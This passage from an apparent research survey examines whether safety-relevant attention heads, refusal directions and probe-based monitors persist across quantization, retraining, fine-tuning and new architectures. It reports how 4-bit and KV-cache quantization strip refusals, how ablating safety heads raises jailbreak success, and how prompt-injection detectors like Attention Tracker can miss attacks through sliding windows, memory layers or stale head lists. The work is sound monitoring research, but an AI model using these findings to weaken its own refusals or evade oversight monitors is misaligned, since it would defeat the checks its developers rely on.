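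Chhabra and Khalili argue that this explains why quantized models tend to be safer than pruned ones. However, they report attack success rates only for the original and pruned models. They also give a compression rate of 50% for every method, which implies about 8 bits per weight if the original weights were 16-bit, so their results may not apply to 4-bit models.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, objects that a cosine of 0.996 means little without the sample size, because two estimates from different prompts can differ by that much in one unchanged model. The paper gives a formula for the similarity to expect from sampling alone:

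expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the length of the activation vector, and ρ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Varshney writes that Chhabra and Khalili did not report n, but Chhabra and Khalili describe using 128 training prompts of each kind. With n = 128 and ρ carried over from a smaller model in the two ways Varshney suggests, the formula gives 0.967 or 0.987. All four published values are higher, so the objection looks weaker than it first appears, although the estimate of ρ is rough.

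Varshney's own experiment supports a distinction between 8 and 4 bits. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity with the original of 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the prompt set had an average similarity of 0.980, so sampling noise does not explain the whole difference. The 4-bit direction was rotated about 15° from the original, slightly less than the smallest rotation Tsatsos found in models after further training. In *Steering Under Compression* (2026), directions for steering a model's behaviour also changed more at 4 bits, where their similarity with the originals was 0.945 to 0.990, compared with 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits.

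### Refusals at the same precision

Refusals can change even when the direction barely does. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared original and quantized versions of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly in any 8-bit version, but 3 to 10% of individual verdicts changed in one of the tests.

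At 4 bits, two models shifted in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

These shifts depended on the particular rounding errors. When Kaya replaced them with shuffled or random errors of the same size, the average shift was close to zero. Adding only half of Llama's real error still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted text. However, Kaya ran only six random controls per model, and two of the three shuffled versions of Llama's error lowered compliance by 6 to 7 points, so part of the effect may not depend on the exact errors. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model.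 The real errors moved activations along the refusal direction as expected, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Finding a stable direction or list of heads therefore can't replace testing the behaviour of each quantized version.

Rounding the keys and values inside the heads carries a separate risk. As a model generates text, it caches them for all earlier tokens, and developers often compress this cache. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the cache but not the weights in eleven models. Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals at 4 bits, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90% at 4 bits, whereas Gemma-2-9B stayed safe at 3 bits and its safety collapsed at 2.

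In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the key-value cache of the first layer alone to 3 bits removed 69% of refusals. In Mistral-7B, rounding the most sensitive layer removed 34%, and 12 layers each caused a loss of more than 10% when rounded. Xu and colleagues tested whole layers, so their results do not identify the heads responsible. But keys determine where a head attends, so rounding the cache could also change the output of a monitor based on attention.

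### Where persistence is well supported

The evidence for persistence is good when weights are quantized to 8 bits. Features, refusal directions and overall refusal rates all stay close to the original, and Varshney cites evidence that frozen probes lose little accuracy from quantization alone. It is therefore reasonable to expect safety heads to keep their roles too, although nobody has compared their rankings directly. When the cache is quantized, the number of bits is a less reliable predictor of how many refusals are lost. Evenly spaced 8-bit rounding removed 0.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, but two 8-bit floating-point formats removed 7% and 30%.

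The evidence at 4 bits is mixed. Careful quantization methods preserve much of the computation, and the retrieval heads in Qwen3-4B still worked, but directions rotate slightly and refusal rates can rise or fall. A list of safety heads from the original model is a sensible starting point at 4 bits, but its scores and alarm thresholds need rechecking. At 2 bits with standard methods, there is little reason to expect any head to keep its function.

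These judgements apply to quantization after training. Quantization-aware training keeps updating the weights while simulating the rounding, so it could move roles between heads, as fine-tuning can. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety, but their results for quantization after training were inconclusive.

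## Retraining from a different random start

Unlike fine-tuning or quantization, retraining the same architecture from a new random seed leaves no link between the old heads and the new ones. Equivalent heads may still develop, but researchers have to search for them. Bali and colleagues published the largest study of this in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their models were small and had no safety training, so evidence on refusal has to come from other studies.

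### The models and the matching rule

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 GPT-style models, the largest with 124 million parameters. Of these, 1,200 came from 24 designs, each trained from 50 random seeds on 2 billion tokens. The designs covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP blocks or none, and Adam or AdamW as the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights). The other ten models were GPT-2 small, trained on 9 billion tokens from five seeds with each optimizer.

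To measure how stable a head is, they take the run it belongs to as the "anchor" and compare it with the other runs of the same design:

1. Run a prompt through the anchor and one other run, and record the attention weights of the head and of every head in the same layer of the other run.
2. Treat each head's weights as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between the lists. It is 1 if the heads attend identically and 0 if their attention never overlaps.
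3. Average the similarity over 100 prompts.
4. Keep the score of the best-matching head.
5. Repeat this for every other run and average the best scores.

In symbols, the stability of head h is

S_h = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_n max_j s(h, j)

where N is the number of runs, n stands for each run other than the anchor, j for each head in the same layer of run n, and s(h, j) is the average similarity from step 3. Because the rule searches the whole layer, the order of the heads does not matter.

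Suppose a layer has heads A, B and C in the anchor and X, Y and Z in another run, with these average similarities:

| Anchor head | X | Y | Z | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | X (0.95) |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | X (0.90) |
| C | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Y (0.70) |

The layer's average stability is 0.85. If the best match for head A in a third run scores 0.65, A's stability over the two comparisons is (0.95 + 0.65)/2 = 0.80.

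### Less stable heads in the middle layers

In one 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40 to 80% of the way through the network.

Bali and colleagues also let each head match a head in any layer, which raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched one in the same layer, but those in the middle layers more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

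If the same pattern holds in a 32-layer chat model, some safety heads should be easier than others to find again after retraining. Zhou and colleagues' most important head in Llama-2-7b-chat, head 2.26, is in the third layer, where heads should be fairly stable. The heads that Huang and colleagues ranked highest in the same model are in the 13th and 17th layers, where heads should be less stable.

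The less stable heads also seem to become relatively more important in later layers. Bali and colleagues zeroed each head's output, measured how much the model's perplexity rose, and correlated that rise with the head's stability within each layer. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, but they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.38 from chance alone, so only the overall trend is informative. Perplexity on general text is also a poor measure of how much a head matters for refusal.

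### Why the best match can overstate stability

In the example, A and B are both matched to X, and no head is matched to Z. The second run may have no head with B's role, but B still scores 0.90 because it resembles X. If each head could be used only once, the best pairing would be A with X, B with Z and C with Y, and the average would fall from 0.85 to 0.70. The average also depends on which run is the anchor, and is 0.73 when starting from X, Y and Z.

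Taking the maximum also favours layers with more heads, because more heads give more chances of a good match. This may be why the gap between the most and least stable layers was slightly smaller in designs with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8.

Redundancy within a layer can also raise match scores. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early or late layer attend in similar ways, while those in the middle layers are more distinct. If all the heads in a layer attend alike, each will have a close match in another run, whatever its role. This similarity may partly explain the high scores in the first layer, and specialization may partly explain the dip in the middle. Comparing each head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads in its own layer would help to separate the two.

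Stability also fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, especially in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of the fall comes from how similarity is calculated. The first token can attend only to itself, and the next few have few tokens to attend to, so all heads look somewhat alike on a short prompt. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on 5 tokens and 0.30 on 50. Two identical heads score 1 at any length. Longer prompts can therefore widen the dip in the middle layers even if the heads are no less alike, but they also distinguish heads better, so their scores are more useful.

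### Similar attention and different roles

The matching rule does not account for what a head writes to the residual stream, so it could give a perfect score to a name mover paired with a negative name mover. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues more generally that a head's attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence of its function.

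Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked in Pythia-410M for heads that connect an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". The heads they found attended to the right word, but under one of their ablation methods, disabling these heads at the end of training did no more damage than disabling comparison heads.

The rule can also miss a function that both runs share. If a single head performs the function in one run and two heads split it in the other, neither of the two may closely match the single head. A stronger test would ablate the matched heads in both runs and compare the effects on the same task.

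### Weight decay

AdamW adds weight decay to Adam, shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. Bali and colleagues found that AdamW made heads clearly more stable than Adam did in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them. The gains were small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. Perplexity was nearly the same with either optimizer.

The researchers tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. Query weight size and head stability were negatively correlated in all ten designs with 8 or 12 layers, though the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. AdamW, which applies weight decay, also kept the heads' outputs smaller, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that unchecked growth makes runs diverge.

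Another possibility is that weight decay erases part of the random start. In the smaller models, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.001% per step, so a weight that received no other updates would end at about 2% of its initial value after the roughly 390,000 steps of training. The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the first.

The result for GPT-2 small is less certain because the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate. The smaller models used the same learning rate with both optimizers, so their gains are better evidence that weight decay helps. Large models are generally trained with weight decay, so the AdamW runs are the closer comparison for them.

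### A similar residual stream in different coordinates

With either optimizer, the residual stream was more similar across seeds than the attention heads were. But Bali and colleagues compared residual streams with a measure that ignores rotation, so the runs could still represent the same information along different directions.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide further evidence that the information itself is similar. They trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, which made ten seeds per size with the originals. Probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, worked about equally well across seeds. But they trained new probes for every model, so this does not show that a probe from one seed would work on another.

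*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) directly tests whether fixed directions carry over, using steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream to change a model's output. Three vectors built on one seed of Pythia-70M, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, were added unchanged to models trained from other seeds. They shifted those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. This measures the size of the shift, not whether it went in the intended direction, so a larger value does not mean the steering worked better. In small two-layer models that shared the same output weights, one of three vectors did transfer cleanly, probably because the shared weights fixed its direction.

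### What separate runs have in common

When a kind of head appears can be much more consistent between seeds than where it appears. Trott studied "one-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes. Trott scored each head by its average attention from each token to the one before. At all four sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves of this highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size. But in Pythia-14M, which has only six layers, the heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

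The curves plot the highest score of any head at each checkpoint. They show that every run develops strong one-back attention, but not whether the same head provides it throughout.

Rivière and Trott found the same split for the heads that link an ambiguous noun to its clarifying word. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia-14M seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. This may not be independent evidence, because the clarifying word always came directly before the noun, so a head that simply attends one position back would score well on both tests.

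Models trained in similar ways can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions, and by the end of training it was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with four options, that means two models give the same answer about 63% of the time if they choose each option equally often. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also became unstable during training and ended with unusually low accuracy. A retrained model can therefore differ from its predecessor because the run went badly, as well as because its heads are arranged differently.

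The choice between solutions is only partly random. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks to combine permutations of five items, a task with six useful sets of matrices. The networks most often learned two of the sets, usually the same two, and none learned the largest. If attention heads behave similarly, training several copies of a model could show which arrangements are common, but not which one the next run will produce.

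### Refusal after retraining

The best evidence on refusal across seeds is behavioural and comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pre-trained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 different datasets, with three seeds each. They then made two versions of each model using the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order. For each of the resulting 150 models, they measured how often it failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and correlated these rates between models.

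| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same pre-training data, but not the seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the seed | 0.779 |

A new pre-training seed therefore changed which jailbreaks worked much more than a new round of safety training did. Changing the data as well made little difference, although the data had more effect on how often a model failed overall. The gap between the first two rows barely changed when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data on one of the 25 datasets, and it also appeared in a smaller sample they labelled by hand.

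Reusing the original seed barely raised the correlation between training runs. One model was trained twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. After safety training, the correlation among the three versions was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. Tiny differences in how GPUs calculate are enough to make two runs diverge, so a developer who keeps the seed should not expect to recreate the same heads.

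These results fit the view that pre-training shapes the parts of the model on which refusal later depends. They do not show that the heads differ, since two models could use equivalent heads and still refuse different prompts because the signals have different strengths. The correlation of 0.811 is also weak evidence that the heads are alike, because all the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks, which would produce some agreement even if their heads differed.

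### Why a list of head numbers fails

Retraining is the hardest case for a list of head numbers because a head's old number doesn't help locate its role in the new model. Suppose a monitor uses ten heads in ten different layers of a model with 32 heads per layer, and every role reappears in its old layer after retraining. Each role has a 1 in 32 chance of landing on its old number, so the chance that all ten numbers are wrong is (31/32)^10, or 73%. For a detector with three heads, like Attention Tracker on Llama-3-8B, it is 91%. These chances are higher if roles can also move to neighbouring layers.

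The failure is also easy to miss, because a retrained model of the same design has a head at every old address. The monitor still runs and produces plausible numbers from the wrong heads. In a smaller model, some of the old addresses may not exist, and the software will probably report an error.

The developer therefore has to repeat the search on the new model. This is quick for injection-tracking heads but takes longer for safety heads, because the developer also needs to generate answers to confirm that ablating the heads weakens refusal. Matching attention patterns with the old model's could suggest candidates but would not replace that check.

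To support a general claim, such as that models of a certain design refuse through a few early heads, researchers need to test several independently trained copies. Training these takes a lot of compute at larger sizes. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each. But Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their own safety-trained models, so researchers could run the same search for safety heads on several seeds and ablate the heads it finds in each.

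## Larger models, other families and new architectures

Head numbers do not carry over to a larger model or a new architecture, so stability here means that the same roles recur. Most of the evidence comes from simple language tasks. In safety work, researchers have repeated the search for injection-tracking heads on two models from 2026, and several papers compare where refusal arises in different model families.

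### Roles that move between heads during training

Tigges and colleagues tracked four tasks over 300 billion tokens of Pythia training: supplying the right name, matching a pronoun to a person's gender, completing a span of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. For each circuit, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

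In Pythia-160M, some heads lost their roles during training. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main "successor head", which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Head 5.9 lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11.0 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

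To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the name task into three steps. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others pass this on so that the name movers avoid the repeated name, and the last group writes the answer. At each checkpoint they identified the heads for each step again and calculated

share = (effect of ablating those heads) / (effect of ablating every component that could affect the same step)

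The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer, and they did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. The researchers looked for the heads again each time, so this is evidence that the roles persisted. A list of heads made at 10 billion tokens would have included head 4.6 and been wrong from 30 billion onwards.

The algorithm was also similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though the smallest, unlike the others, did not use heads that detect duplicate tokens. Copy-suppression heads, such as GPT-2 small's head 10.7, hurt performance in GPT-2 small by making the right name less likely, but helped in Pythia by making the wrong name less likely.

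Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components. These circuits also tended to change less from checkpoint to checkpoint. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one model family and four simple tasks.

These changes of role took much more training than a typical fine-tuning run involves. Head 4.6 kept its role for about 26 billion tokens of training, whereas fine-tuning on 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each uses 10 million, about 2,600 times fewer. The result is more relevant to a developer who continues pre-training than to one who adds safety tuning. But token counts are only a rough guide, because fine-tuning can train one behaviour much more intensively.

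### Evidence from a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied methods used on small models to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. They studied how it chooses a letter when answering multiple-choice questions. They found that 45 components supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Of these, 32 were attention heads, or 0.6% of the model's 5,120. A function can therefore depend on a small share of heads even in a much larger model.

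Explaining those heads was harder than finding them. Some "correct letter" heads attended to the letter of the right answer and copied it. Lieberum and colleagues proposed that these heads pick out an item by its position in a list, but this only partly explained their behaviour when random letters replaced A, B, C and D.

A smaller Chinchilla model would not have helped, because the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter only 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 68% for the larger model. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, rather than that the task is inherently hard to learn. Either way, some attention-head roles may have no equivalent in a smaller model, so a search there would miss them.

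Successor heads are better evidence that the same role recurs across families. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested each head's output by passing a token such as "Monday" through the model's first MLP block and the head's value and output matrices, then checking whether "Tuesday" scored higher than every other day. A head qualified if it passed for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. Chance can't explain a pass, since a head choosing at random among the numbers from 1 to 200 would be right only 0.5% of the time.

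Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and described this as evidence for weak universality. Their test doesn't depend on where a head attends, which avoids the main weakness of matching heads by attention patterns. But a head in any layer can pass it. In Pythia-1.4B the strongest successor head was 12.0, about halfway through the 24 layers, whereas in Pythia-160M the role moved towards head 11.0, in the last of 12 layers.

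### Three architectures with different histories

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared the training of three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP block with many alternatives and uses only a few of them for each token. Xu studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", they attend to B and make the model more likely to predict it next. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a baseline.

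All three models developed induction heads early, but the first and final lists of these heads overlapped little, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, the overlap was low because more heads joined later, while all the early ones remained. In OLMoE, the scores of the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 to 3 or less.

Ablation showed that a head whose score falls may either stop contributing to the task or contribute in a different way. Three early induction heads in Pythia came to attend mostly to the first token of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on the repetition task by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not measurably lower it at the end of training. OLMoE's head 6.1 also stopped attending in the induction pattern, and its score fell from 156 to 1. Zeroing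 it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large effect given that total accuracy was then only 4 to 5%. The head had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, a step that induction depends on.

A search for safety heads could make the same mistake. If a head moved from writing refusal to detecting harmful content, a score based on the refusal direction would no longer select it, even though refusals might still depend on it. Xu trained no new copies and had one seed per model, so what happened to any particular head may be due to chance in that run, but turnover appeared in all three models.

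### Injection-tracking heads in 2026 models

In the five models that Hung and colleagues tested for Attention Tracker, most injection-tracking heads were in the first few or middle layers. This is only loose agreement between models, since those two regions cover much of the network.

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey repeated the selection on two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which have 35 billion and 26 billion total parameters. They chose the heads using the same kind of short calibration sentences as before, then tested them on a more varied set of 2,000 injections in material such as support tickets, emails and code. A clear label separated the user's task from the external content. An AI judge decided whether the model had obeyed each injection. The table gives AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

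| Measure | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads selected | 19 | 12 |
| AUROC, all attacks | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| AUROC, attacks that succeeded | 0.949 | 0.887 |
| AUROC, attacks that failed | 0.691 | 0.636 |
| Share of attacks that succeeded | 40% | 28% |

The AUROC for all attacks is the average of the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks, weighted by the number of attacks in each group. For Qwen, 40% of the attacks succeeded, so the overall AUROC is 0.40 × 0.949 + 0.60 × 0.691 = 0.794. If only 10% had succeeded, it would have been 0.72 with the same heads and detector. Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that succeeded, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma, so the proportion of successful attacks does not represent what a deployed model would face.

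These results support the view that the function recurs. A rule from 2024 found suitable heads in two new models, and attention in those heads separated successful attacks from harmless inputs well, even though the attacks were much more varied than the sentences used to choose the heads. However, Gupta and Tembey report no comparison with random heads. Hung and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.821 on one dataset by averaging over every head in Llama-3-8B, so part of the signal may be spread across many heads.

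The results provide no evidence for a fixed list of heads that applies across models, because Gupta and Tembey chose new heads for each model, did not publish the heads' positions and did not test a list from an older model. The same rule also selected different numbers of heads, from about three in Llama-3-8B to 19 in Qwen3.6.

They also used the ratio in Hung's public code, not the published formula. The choice matters when comparing models, because the share of heads that act as attention sinks varies. Xu found that share to be 58% in the final Pythia model, 76% in OLMoE and 81% in OLMo. If a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.08 to the task and 0.02 to the external content, the published formula gives 0.08 and the ratio gives 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 0.80. With the published formula, a threshold from one model could fail in another just because more attention goes to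 the first token.

A detector's performance can also depend on the model family. Gupta and Tembey compared Attention Tracker with four other methods that read a model's internal state. A probe trained to recognise exposure to an injection had the highest overall AUROC of the five on Qwen, at 0.836, and the lowest on Gemma, at 0.683. Attention Tracker was the best of the five at picking out successful attacks on both models, which is more convincing than a high score on only one.

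### How far refusal heads agree across families

The most direct comparison of refusal heads found them at different depths in different model families. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B the same additional refusal training. In the tuned Llama and Qwen models, the heads most closely aligned with refusal lay at least 80% of the way through the network. In Gemma they were spread from 12% to 60%, or roughly layers 5 to 25 of 42. The shared training data can't explain this difference, but the companies' earlier training could.

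Differences between search methods can be just as large. In Llama-2, Zhou's most important head was in a much earlier layer than Huang's. By contrast, *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025), which adapted Zhou's method to models that process images and text, again found the top ten safety heads concentrated in early layers. Ablating five of them raised attack success by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B. Both models use language models from the Llama-2 family, so the agreement with Zhou may come from the shared model family and method, and is weak evidence that safety heads are generally in early layers.

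Families may also respond differently to the same kind of ablation. *Critical Safety Attention Heads* compared two models from each of the DeepSeek, Llama and StableLM families. Zeroing heads did the most damage in DeepSeek, while flattening their attention did the most in Llama. StableLM was sensitive to several kinds of ablation. A search that only flattens attention might therefore work well on Llama but miss important heads in DeepSeek.

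The broad order of the computation is more consistent across models than the positions of the heads. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured whole layers, not individual heads, in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all 36 models, attention outputs distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than MLP outputs did, with the largest gap in early layers. In all 18 tuned models, the MLP blocks did more than attention to shift the model towards refusing harmful prompts, mostly in late layers.

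Weng and colleagues still had to calibrate their detector separately for each model. They selected attention layers where a probe best detected harmful prompts, and MLP layers that began to promote refusal soon afterwards. Some of their choices are below, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | Total layers | Attention layers selected | MLP layers selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11–13 | 14–18 |
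| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18–21 | 21–23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 38–39 | 39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18–23 | 28–31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 48 | 25–28 | 32–35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60 | 36–39 | 50–52 |

The depth of the selected attention layers does not transfer reliably even within a family. These layers start about halfway through Qwen3-8B but are the last two in Qwen3-14B. The depths are closer in the two Gemma-4 models, at 53 to 60% of the way through the smaller one and 61 to 66% through the larger.

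Some of the variation comes from the selection procedure. When Weng and colleagues chose the layers using 50 pairs of prompts instead of 100, the choices for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B barely changed, but in Llama-3.1-8B the selected attention layers became 10 to 17 and the MLP layers became 22 and 23. The rule selects MLP layers that come after the last selected attention layer, so a change in the attention layers can also change the MLP layers. A difference of a few layers between two families could therefore be noise.

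The link between the two stages also varied in strength. Weng and colleagues swapped attention outputs between harmful and harmless prompts, which shifted the model towards or away from refusal, and then restored the later MLP outputs. In runs without reasoning, restoring the MLP outputs removed 64 to 87% of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B wherever the original shift was clear, but only 11 to 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. Knowing the usual order of the stages helps when searching a new model, but it isn't enough to identify the components that matter.

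Different models may base refusal on different information. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In OLMo, swapping parts of the internal state between requests showed that refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the broader information behind the model's moral judgements. Llama's refusals appeared to use that broader information, and the result for Qwen was unclear. The full causal test covered only OLMo, so these differences are tentative. If they hold, a head that carries the harm signal could matter more in OLMo than a similar head in Llama.

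Refusal does not require attention heads. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) took a refusal direction from a transformer and mapped it into Falcon-Mamba, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. Removing the mapped direction made Falcon-Mamba answer harmful requests. This is strong evidence that the direction serves the same function in both models, but a list of attention heads cannot be applied to Falcon-Mamba because it has none.

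### Limits set by the architecture

Hybrid models combine attention layers with layers that use a running memory. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only 10 of the 40 layers have full attention (layers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39). The other 30 compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory and have no attention weight for each token, so Attention Tracker can't select heads from them. If a list of heads from an ordinary 40-layer model were spread evenly over its layers, three-quarters of those heads would have no counterpart in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

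An injected instruction can also influence the answer through the memory layers, which an attention monitor doesn't cover. Weng and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-9B, another hybrid, show that these layers can carry safety information. The layer they selected for recognising harm was layer 19, a full-attention layer, when reasoning was on, but layer 16, a memory layer of a type called DeltaNet, when it was off. A monitor limited to attention heads would have missed the selected layer with reasoning off. The full-attention layers can still be informative, at least for injections in short, clearly labelled prompts, as the high AUROC on successful attacks in Qwen3.6 shows.

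Some models also limit how far back a head can attend. In Gemma-2, every other layer uses sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 4,096 tokens. If the user's instruction comes 6,000 tokens before the end of the prompt, a head in one of these layers gives it no attention, with or without an injection. A head that tracks injections well on short calibration sentences could therefore be useless on a long document.

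Grouped-query attention creates a different problem because several heads share one set of keys and values. In Llama-2-7b, each of the 32 heads in a layer has its own set. Llama-3-8B also has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets, so four heads share each one. Heads that share a set can still attend to different tokens because each has its own queries, and they can produce different outputs because each has its own output matrix.

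When attention heads share key and value matrices, ablating one head can affect the others. Zhou and colleagues flatten a head's attention by shrinking either its query matrix or its key matrix. Both methods affect only one head in Llama-2-7b, but in Llama-3-8B four heads share each key and value matrix, so shrinking the keys flattens the attention of all four, and shrinking the values weakens all four. To compare single heads across these designs, researchers need to alter the queries or the head's own output. Fine-tuning that changes a shared key matrix can also shift the attention of all four heads at once, so changes in their scores are not independent evidence.

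Grouping makes heads slightly easier to match between seeds. Reordering the 32 heads of a Llama-3-8B layer leaves the model's output unchanged only if heads move within their groups or whole groups move together. That leaves 8! × (4!)⁸, or about 4.4 × 10^15, possible orders, compared with 2.6 × 10^35 for a Llama-2-7b layer. But two training runs could divide the same roles between groups differently, so researchers can't assume that whole groups will match.

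A monitor also needs the attention weights, which fast attention code such as FlashAttention normally does not return because it calculates a head's output in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, that table would have about a billion entries per head and take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry. Gupta and Tembey had to run Attention Tracker with slower "eager" code, which does store the table. The detector therefore adds almost no overhead only if the model already runs on eager code.

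Attention Tracker only uses the attention from the last token of the prompt, so a developer could keep the fast code and, for each selected head, separately compare the last token's query with the stored keys. For the same prompt, this takes 32,000 comparisons per head instead of a billion. The developer would have to change the software that runs the model and adapt the changes for each new attention design.

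## Monitors that stay fixed while the model changes

Linear probes appeal to developers as monitors because they take almost no compute to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), found that probes on a model's own activations detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. But a probe is a fixed set of weights fitted to one version of a model. A developer who updates the model without refitting the probe assumes that the new activations still resemble the old ones. Several studies tested this assumption in 2026, but their probes used the residual stream rather than specific attention heads, so the results apply only indirectly to head-based monitors.

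### Frozen probes after quantization and fine-tuning

Duan ran the broadest test, published in June 2026, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes did four tasks:

- detecting harmful requests
- detecting personal information in a text
- telling unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording (the XSTest prompts), which Duan calls the refusal-compliance task
- recognising high-stakes situations, in prompts built from templates.

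Duan trained logistic regression probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. He trained them at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the data, then froze them and used them to score the same test prompts on updated versions of the model. There were twelve updates, three of them available only for Qwen. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training subset.

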